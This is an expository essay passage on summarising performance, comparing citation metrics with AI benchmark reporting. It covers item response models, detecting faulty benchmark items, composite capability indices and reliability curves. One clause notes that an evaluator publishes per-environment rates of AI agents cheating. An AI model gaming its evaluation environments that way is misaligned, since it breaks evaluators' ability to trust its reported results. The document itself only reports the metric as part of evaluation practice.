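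They imagine 200 articles, 100 of high value and 100 of low value. Journal A published 80 of the high-value articles and 20 of the low-value ones, and Journal B published the rest. An assessor who wants to find the high-value articles can pick either the 100 highly cited articles or the 100 in Journal A, which has the higher impact factor. In one scenario, 90% of high-value articles are highly cited and 90% of low-value articles aren't. In the other, both figures are 70%.

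| | Citations right 90% of the time | Citations right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited articles in Journal A | 74 | 62 |
| Highly cited articles in Journal B | 26 | 38 |
| High-value articles found by citations | 90 | 70 |
| High-value articles found by journal | 80 | 80 |

Journal A has the higher impact factor in both scenarios because errors in the citation counts of individual articles largely cancel out over a whole journal. Judging articles by their journal therefore identifies 80 high-value articles in either scenario, and judging them by their own citation counts works better only if those counts are right more than 80% of the time.

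Citations can be skewed whether or not a journal's articles differ much in value. If a few articles are far more valuable than the rest, the average describes most of them badly. But if the articles have similar value and a few became famous by luck, the average may be a better guide to each article's value than its own citation count. Adler and colleagues' comparisons of randomly chosen papers can't distinguish these cases, because they use citations to measure which paper is better.

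Waltman and Traag also simulated 2,000 articles in 20 journals, with realistically skewed citations, and tried to find the most valuable 10%. The impact factor did better than citations when peer review was at least moderately accurate and citations were at least moderately noisy. When peer review was very inaccurate, every journal published a mixture of good and bad articles, and citations always did better. A weighted average of the two usually did better than either one alone. With moderately accurate peer review, an average that gave the impact factor a weight of 25% did better than citations alone unless the citations had almost no noise.

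Nobody knows which scenario is closer to reality. Leydesdorff (2017), replying on a bibliometrics mailing list, questioned the assumption that articles in the same journal have similar value. Waltman and Traag cite a British comparison in which journal measures and citations agreed about equally well with expert judgements, but the experts could see where each article had appeared. After peer review, Waltman and Traag (2020) changed the end of their title from "need not be wrong" to "Statistically flawed or not?" and left the analysis almost unchanged.

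The same choice arises when a user wants to predict whether an AI model will succeed at a new item. The user can rely on the model's benchmark average or try the model once on a similar item. If the average is 80%, a user who relies on it will always predict success and be right 80% of the time. A user who goes by the one trial is right when the model succeeds at both items or fails at both. If the two items have the same success rate p, the chance of this is p² + (1 − p)².

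| The model's success rates | Correct predictions from the average | Correct predictions from one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every item | 80% | 68% |
| 95% on four fifths of items, 20% on the rest | 80% | 86% |
| 100% on four fifths of items, 0% on the rest | 80% | 100% |

At 80% accuracy, a single trial predicts a model's result better than its average does only if the standard deviation of the success rates is above about 24 percentage points. In DiagnosticIQ, the maintenance benchmark, it averaged 22 points across rules. With that spread, predictions for a model with 75% accuracy would be right slightly more often if based on its average (75%) than on one trial of another question about the same rule (72%).

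Combining the two works better still, as it did for journals and citations. In the middle row, a user who knows how the success rates are spread can forecast a 91% chance of success after one success on a similar item and a 35% chance after one failure. All of this assumes that the new items resemble the benchmark. The ADeLe Team, who advocate a different approach to evaluation, point out that this assumption fails for general-purpose models because people use them for a growing range of tasks.

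### When the number of right answers says everything

Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it keeps everything the data say about some unknown quantity, provided that the assumed statistical model is true. The number of right answers is sufficient for ability under the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests. In this model, success depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty z:

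success rate = σ(θ − z)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − z). The model also assumes that, for a given ability, success on one item doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The probability of a particular set of results is then the product of the probabilities for each item:

P(results) = e^(θ × S) × e^(−Z) / D(θ)

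S is the number of items solved and Z is the sum of their difficulties. D(θ) is the product of 1 + e^(θ − z) over all the items, solved or not, so it doesn't depend on the results. The factor e^(−Z) depends on which items the test-taker solved, but it doesn't contain θ. The results and the ability θ appear together only in e^(θ × S), so S is all an evaluator needs from the results to estimate θ.

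Suppose a test has an easy item of difficulty −1 and a hard item of difficulty 1. An AI model is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to solve only the easy item as to solve only the hard one. This ratio is the same for every ability, so solving only the hard item is no more typical of a strong model than of a weak one. Success on the hard item suggests higher ability, but failure on the easy item suggests lower ability, and the two cancel exactly.

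*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) also proves the converse, that the Rasch model must hold if the number of right answers is sufficient. Two sets of results have the same total if they differ only in which of two items the test-taker solved. The ratio of their probabilities therefore can't depend on ability, or the choice of item would give information about ability that the total doesn't. This ratio equals the odds of success on one item divided by the odds on the other. If it is the same at every ability level for every pair of items, all the items must have the same curve, shifted only by their difficulty.

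This is a demanding condition. Under the Rasch model, two AI models with the same expected accuracy have the same success rate on every item, so Steady and Split couldn't both exist on one benchmark. A more able model must also do better on every item. Xu and Wu's upgrades break this rule, because the newer models did reliably worse on some items even when their overall accuracy rose. The rule still held, or nearly held, for most items, so counting right answers may lose only a little information about those upgrades.

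Accuracy estimates the share of similar new items that an AI system will solve, even if the Rasch model is false. The Rasch model matters for the stronger claim that, once accuracy is known, the individual results add no information about the system's ability.

### Unequal items and several abilities

Some items separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a slope a:

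success rate = σ(a × (θ − z))

The same derivation now gives e^(θ × T), where T is the sum of the slopes of the solved items. If the slopes are known, T is sufficient, but the number of right answers isn't. Suppose AI Model A solves two items, each with a slope of 0.5, while Model B solves only one item, with a slope of 2. A has more right answers, but its T is 1 and B's is 2, so B has the higher estimated ability. One number is still enough, but the evaluator needs results on individual items to calculate it.

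On a multiple-choice test, a right answer to a hard item deserves less credit if it comes from a weak model, which probably guessed. Each item's weight then depends on the ability that the evaluator is trying to estimate, so no fixed weighted total is sufficient.

When a benchmark tests two abilities, the evaluator needs at least two numbers. Suppose a benchmark has 50 mathematics items and 50 coding items, and the Rasch model holds within each subject. One AI model solves 30 of each, and another solves all 50 in mathematics but only 10 in coding. Both have 60 right answers, so the overall total doesn't show the difference. The evaluator can publish just the two subject totals for each AI model, because they contain all the information in its 100 results about the two abilities.

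The h-index isn't sufficient under a common model of skewed data, the Pareto distribution. If every paper has at least m citations and m is known, the density at c citations is

α × m^α / c^(α + 1)

where a smaller α means a longer tail. Multiplying the densities for n papers gives

α^n × m^(nα) / (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(α + 1)

The citation counts appear only as a product, so for a given number of papers, the sufficient statistic for α is that product, or equivalently the sum of the logarithms of the counts. One paper with 1,000 citations and one with 10 provide the same evidence about α as two papers with 100 each, because both products are 10,000.

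Ten papers with 10 citations each and ten with 100 each both have an h of 10, but the base-10 logarithms of their citation counts sum to 10 and 20. The sum of logarithms is also a scoring rule, so it avoids the inconsistencies that Waltman and van Eck found in h. But it works only for papers with at least one citation. Real citation counts are also often closer to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, and describing that curve takes two numbers, the mean and the spread. A hiring committee may care about something other than the distribution's shape.

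### Using the Rasch model to find faulty items

Truong and colleagues use the Rasch model to look for mistakes in benchmarks. If the Rasch model holds, an AI model that solves one item is more likely to solve any other, because solving an item suggests higher ability. So results on any two items should never be negatively correlated across AI models, apart from chance, and every item should be positively correlated with the total score. An item that breaks these rules may have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a faulty grader.

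They tested this on nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 AI models each. For each benchmark, experts examined the 50 items with the most suspicious correlations. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real fault. In one item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread the numeral seven in the correct answer as a three.

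Judging the success rate requires knowing how common faults are overall. When Truong and colleagues had people check the first 100 GSM8K items, about 30 were faulty, nearly all because of the grader, so checking randomly chosen items would also have found many faults. In a separate test on 997 GSM8K items with 88 known faults, not counting grading problems, their method found faults faster than two simpler ones, but no single version of it found all 88.

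Faults like these can change a model's rank substantially. Truong and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after an earlier team revised the benchmark.

A suspicious correlation doesn't prove that an item is faulty. If a benchmark measures two abilities, an item that rewards one at the expense of the other can correlate negatively with good items. On a safety test, for example, an item that rewards answering a harmless request may correlate negatively with items that reward refusal. The method also needs many different AI models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

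### How well the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each AI model's capability by applying the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of individual items. The fit minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme estimates. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

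Ho and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. The average R² was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. These figures are somewhat inflated because the scores being predicted were also used to determine the capabilities.

A better test is whether the capability scores predict something that wasn't used to calculate them. Hirsch defended the h-index in the same way. Ho and colleagues fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the METR time horizon, using about 60% of the AI models that had one. On the remaining models, the R² was 0.85. The median for single benchmarks was 0.62, among the 18 with enough data. Some single benchmarks did better than the capability score, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but that figure came from only about ten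 models.

The combined index predicted time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, but it was less accurate for specialised models. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index despite being very capable in its own field. It now also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

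Another weakness, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight. Suppose an AI model scores 70% on one benchmark and 50% on another, both with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Ignoring the small penalty, the best-fitting capability is 0.41, which predicts 60% on both. If someone splits the first benchmark into two halves and the model scores 70% on each, the best-fitting capability rises to 0.55, which predicts 63.3%, even though the model's answers are the same.

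A Rasch model fitted to individual items wouldn't have this problem, because grouping the items differently wouldn't change the estimate. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because results on individual items weren't available for many benchmarks.

### Do AI models have a general ability?

The index works as well as it does because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

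But newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks will correlate across many years of models even if the abilities they test are barely related. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed this trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. A single factor (a weighted sum of the five scores) accounted for 90% of the variation before the correction and 77% after it. Release dates therefore explain only a small part of this general factor, at least in this sample.

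Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for those after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a decline.

Model size is another possible explanation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor across a large collection of open models looked like a proxy for their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which influence the scores. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that estimates abilities without separating out size. A user can still rely on a number that mostly reflects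 size, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks measure general reasoning.

The general factor's share also varies with the choice of benchmarks and models. It was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models on ten benchmarks. It was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analyzed newer benchmarks from the index's own data. Its second factor was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on that factor were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models.

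The same article offers two explanations for the general factor. A single underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or the abilities may be separate but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores today. Under the second explanation, one number would become less informative if developers began to concentrate on different tasks.

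*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives stronger evidence for a second factor. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions were most accurate when they described each model with two numbers. Where they had complete results, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation.

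Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) were enough to predict a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This is accurate enough to decide which tests are worth running, but half the predictions miss by more than 3.93 points, and the top models' scores often differ by less than that. They caution that a benchmark with a predictable score can still reveal where a model fails.

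These analyses can detect only the abilities that the benchmarks test. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point mathematically and treats the number of significant factors as the minimum number of abilities. For instance, a set of tests with no creative tasks can't reveal a separate creative ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity in 83 models across six domains and found a common factor that explained 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, so some models are more creative than their reasoning scores would predict.

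Uneven abilities can be compatible with a general factor. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave parts of a standard human IQ test to older models such as GPT-4o. The models generally scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, but most were below the 1st percentile on visual reasoning. Such a profile would be extraordinary in a person. But if every model has the same weakness, a single number can still rank the models correctly. However, a reader may assume that a model with a high score is good at everything, as a person with that score might be.

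Even when one general ability explains most of the differences between models, a single score can be a poor basis for choosing among the best. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 open models to 14,042 questions to estimate two abilities for each model, one in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one in all other subjects. The two abilities were almost perfectly correlated (0.965). Yet the top 50 models by overall accuracy would leave out about 11 of the 50 best at STEM subjects.

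As with h and total citations, the correlation is high partly because the models vary so widely, from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. The top 50 are more alike, so luck and small differences between subjects affect their order more. A buyer who wants to avoid the weakest models can safely use the overall score, but one choosing a model for engineering work from the top 50 should look at the scientific and technical results.

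## What should be reported beside the score?

A buyer can look up a model's results on engineering questions only if somebody publishes them. For a similar reason, critics of the impact factor asked journals to publish the citation distribution behind it, a chart of how many recent papers have no citations, one citation, two and so on.

### The citation chart and its critics

By July 2015 the biologist Stephen Curry had started asking journals for these charts, and the *EMBO Journal* had agreed (*Skewering the impact factor*, Responsible Metrics, 2015). The Royal Society began publishing them for all its journals that year (Curry, *Jolly good fellows*, Occam's Typewriter, 2015), and Royle also lists *PeerJ* and *Nature Chemistry* among the first to respond. Curry, Larivière and seven journal representatives then proposed that journals in general publish the charts, in *A simple proposal for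 the publication of journal citation distributions* (2016). They plotted 11 journals with impact factors from under 3 to over 30, and the charts overlapped so much that nobody could infer a paper's citations from its journal's average. Kiermer, Larivière and MacCallum added charts for all seven PLOS journals in *Measuring Up*, but Thomson Reuters, which owned the data, didn't let them publish the raw counts.

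Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, doubted in The Scholarly Kitchen that a chart of a journal's citation distribution would reduce misuse of the impact factor. In his comparison of *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, papers averaged 8.1 and 7.9 citations respectively. Both journals had a median of 6, and the middle half of papers in each had between 3 and 10. A reader who studied the charts would conclude that the journals performed about equally, which is much easier to see from the two impact factors.

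Kent Anderson, another publishing executive, objected in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Optical illusions* (2016) that charts can mislead. In one set, the chart for *PLOS ONE* looked as tall as the one for *Nature*, but its axis was in thousands of papers, so a casual reader would miss that more than 12,000 of the journal's papers had no citations. He also expected authors to see the long tail and assume their own paper would end up in it.

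Curry replied to Davis that the charts were meant to remind assessors that a paper in any journal may have many citations or few, not to compare journals. Davis's example doesn't count against that purpose, but he was right about comparisons, since journals with the same impact factor usually have similar distributions.

By 2018 *PNAS* had also adopted the charts, as had *Acta Crystallographica Section A*, the journal whose average had once soared because of a single software article. But Curry wrote in Occam's Typewriter's *Ready-made citation distributions are a boost for responsible research assessment* (2018) that the practice had spread more slowly than he had hoped. That June Clarivate, which by then published the impact factor, added distributions to its annual journal reports. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *2017 journal impact factors feature citation distributions* (2018),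 the new charts had a standard format, which answered part of Anderson's objection, and came with separate medians for research articles and reviews. However, they didn't include the journal's name, and users couldn't download them as images.

### Did the charts change anyone's behaviour?

There is little sign that publishers have played down the journal impact factor, as the San Francisco Declaration asks them to. *Impact metrics on publisher platforms* (Hinchliffe and Parkin, 2025) looked at two journals from each of 12 large publishers, 11 of which had signed the declaration. The impact factor was the only journal metric that all 12 displayed, and it was usually the most prominent. The study had no earlier data, so the impact factor may have been even more prominent before the declaration.

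In *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility*, Hrynaszkiewicz, Novich and colleagues (2026) questioned 485 biologists who had recently served on hiring or grant committees. In 2022, four years after Clarivate added the charts, 57% said they judged the credibility of research partly by the journal's reputation, the laboratory's reputation or the impact factor. Times Higher Education's *Journal impact factors still exert ‘undue influence’* (2026) reports that 48% used the journal's reputation and only 19% the impact factor. A chart of citations may do little to sway people who rely on a journal's name.

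The respondents weren't a random sample, and the survey wasn't repeated over time. A better test would give some committees the chart and others only the impact factor, then compare their decisions. Even so, the survey suggests one reason charts might not help. Fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with their ability to judge credibility, and citation counts can't show whether a paper's methods were sound.

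### Six ways to show a benchmark result

AI evaluators have more to gain from publishing distributions, because models with the same accuracy can have very different ones, as Steady and Split did. In this invented example, a company tests its current model and a possible replacement on five spreadsheet tasks (items 1 to 5) and five email tasks (items 6 to 10). Each model attempts each task ten times.

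| Successes in ten trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 64% |
| New model | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 68% |

These are item-level results, and a reader who has them can work out all the other displays.

A histogram of success rates per item shows how many items the model solves always, sometimes or never. The old model solves five items at least 90% of the time, two at most 10% of the time, and three at rates in between. The new model solves every item between 40% and 80% of the time, so it can solve each one but is not fully dependable on any of them.

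A table by subdomain shows where the models differ. On spreadsheets, accuracy falls from 96% to 74%, and on email it rises from 32% to 62%.

A paired table lists the items gained and lost, five of each here, and can point to individual tasks worth checking. But a fall from ten successes to eight on one item could easily be luck. A subdomain table gives firmer evidence about each kind of task. The new model succeeded in 37 of 50 spreadsheet trials and the old one in 48, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

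The fifth display, from *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), is a curve showing the share of items that the model solves at or above each level of reliability.

| Success rate of at least | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: share of items | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| New model: share of items | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

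The old model's curve slopes down gently to 50%, stays there from 70% to 90% reliability, and then falls to 30%. The new model's curve stays at the top until 40% reliability, then falls steeply, crossing the old one between 70% and 80% and reaching zero at 90%. A company that needs nine successes in ten should keep the old model, at least for half of these tasks.

The area under the curve is the accuracy. An item with six successes counts in the first six columns of the table, so averaging each row gives 64% and 68% again. The other familiar measures are weighted averages of the same curve. If G(τ) is its height at reliability τ, then

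pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × G(τ) dτ

pass^k = ∫ kτ^(k−1) × G(τ) dτ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For five attempts, half the weight in pass@5 falls on reliability levels below 13%, and half the weight in pass^5 on levels above 87%. If the observed success rates are the true ones, the new model leads on pass@5 by 99% to 83%, and the old model leads on pass^5 by 43% to 18%. The new model in fact leads on pass@k for every k, although the old one is better for anyone who needs 80% reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* recommends the curve because it shows such crossings.

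Estimating the curve takes more trials than estimating the average. A model that solves an item 80% of the time has an 11% chance of solving it in all ten of ten trials, so a curve based on a few trials makes some items look more reliable than they are and others less reliable.

Error bars, the last display, show how much of a difference could be luck. The new model's four-point gain has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points either way if the company cares only about these ten tasks, and about 18 points if the tasks represent a larger population of tasks. So the company can't conclude from accuracy that the new model is better overall, though it has good evidence that the new model is worse at spreadsheets.

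### Where the variation comes from

NIST described the difference between those two margins in its account of a longer report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report tests 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, using generalised linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer depend on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve.

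Fitting such a model separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, which can help an evaluator plan the next test. If most of the variation is between questions, adding questions will narrow the error bars on the estimated score for similar new questions more than repeating the old ones. If the AI model often gives different answers to the same question, more attempts per question will help too.

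The method also estimates how hard each question is. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI. For the larger population of questions, Keller and colleagues obtained narrower error bars than with simpler methods. These error bars are trustworthy only if the method's assumptions fit the data, so evaluators need to publish them too.

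### Calls to publish item-level results

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Science* for reporting results in more detail. They gave the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists with the system, even though the individual cases are a reason to use both.

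Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break results down by features that might affect performance, to design benchmarks that vary those features, and to release the result and details of every item. Few did so at the time. They cite a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

The 2026 position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a similar request. Its archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million responses in a common format that also records how each model was tested. Coverage varies from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

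In one of the paper's analyses, researchers took a test of basic deduction from an older collection called bAbI and grouped its items by which models solved them. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily fears. The groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models apparently differed partly in which animal they tended to name, and in a benchmark average, correct answers produced by that habit would have counted as deduction.

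### What developers release now

Published results still usually lack the details needed to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's output.

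Settings were missing most often for results that developers reported themselves. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. It included none of the basic settings for the developers' results and an average of 16.6% of them for the outside evaluators' results. Some settings may have been lost when the results were collected, partly from leaderboards, so these figures may exaggerate how little developers disclose.

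Readers can rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the results differed by more than 5%. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't tell without the settings.

Some evaluators release much more than a single score. HELM has published results for individual items, and Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for each environment. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports the average score, pass@k and pass^k side by side.

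### Leaks, expense and selective reading

Publishing the items makes it easier for them to leak into training data, so some evaluators keep them secret. NIST's evaluation programme, announced in July 2026, tests models on data that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The position paper on item-level data argues that evaluators can instead delay publication, restrict access or hold some items back. It adds that publishing items helps developers remove them from training data, though only if developers want to.

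An evaluator can also publish each item's number, subject and results but withhold the question and the models' answers, since an answer marked correct reveals the correct answer to the item. Readers could still produce all six displays. They could also look for the suspicious correlations that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items, but they would need the questions to confirm a fault.

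Releasing existing results takes little more than formatting and storage, but running more trials is expensive. The Artificial Analysis index uses about 6,250 trials for around 5,150 items. Running each item 50 times, as Xu and Wu did, would take about 257,500 trials per model, 41 times as many. Repeating only a random sample of items, or those that matter most to the buyer, would cost less.

Reporting more numbers also creates more opportunities to pick a misleading one. If two equally good models have results in 20 independent subdomains, and a reader tests each difference at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. A developer can also advertise the subdomain where its model did best by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing important breakdowns in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. Reuel and colleagues'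 collection has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty for every benchmark.

Extra measures can quickly add up. Princeton University researchers, commenting on the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and used twelve measures of reliability on 14 models. That makes 168 figures before splitting them by benchmark, so a reader needs to know in advance which ones matter for the decision.

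### Where to put the pass mark

Buyers and regulators often have to say yes or no, so they need a threshold. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical details. Evaluation Cards therefore presents the same data both as a plain-language summary and as a detailed version for researchers.

The pass rate can depend heavily on the cut-off. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, passes a task if its quality score is at least 85% and no part of it is very poor. At that cut-off, 31.7% of runs pass. At 75%, 53.9% would pass, and at 95%, only 7.4%. The ranking of the agents changes much less, with a correlation of 0.87 between the rankings at 85% and 95%. Nearby cut-offs also give similar rankings in *Claw-Eval*. The exact cut-off therefore matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which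 agent is best than to one who wants to know how much of the work will be good enough to use.

A score judged against a pass mark also needs an error bar. On a test of 100 items, a model with a true accuracy of 88% would reach a 90% pass mark about a third of the time. A cautious regulator could require the lower end of the score's margin of error to be above the mark. This would give developers a reason to support larger tests.

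The reliability curve offers a more useful threshold. A company might require a model to succeed at least 99% of the time on each of at least 95% of its invoice tasks. Checking this takes a lot of testing, because establishing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure for even one task. The company might do better to test fewer tasks thoroughly and have people check the rest.

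### A summary for each decision

The best summary depends on what the reader has to decide:

| Decision | Main figure | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow AI progress over many years | Composite index or time horizon | Error bars and any change of tests |
| Choose a model for varied office work | Accuracy on similar tasks | Subdomain table and price |
| Run one job repeatedly without supervision | Share of tasks above the required reliability | Number of trials per task |
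| Use a model whose output a program can check | pass@k for the affordable number of attempts | Cost per attempt |
| Replace a model that already works | Paired table of gains and losses | Results on the company's own critical tasks |
| Release a model that could cause rare, serious harm | Estimated failure rate with its upper limit | Severity of failures and a tail forecast |
| Repair a benchmark | Item-level results | Questions, answers and marking rules |

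A developer deciding whether to train a model further might look at the gap between accuracy and pass@k, which reveals problems the model can solve but often doesn't. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after training, so the gap can suggest where to try more training but not how much improvement to expect.

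Curry thinks anyone who quotes an h-index should also show the citation distribution, and he has published his own. A hiring committee with a shortlist of five scientists could go further and ask for a table listing each candidate's papers, with the citations and number of authors for each, because long author lists distort h badly. The table would also help the committee choose which papers to read.
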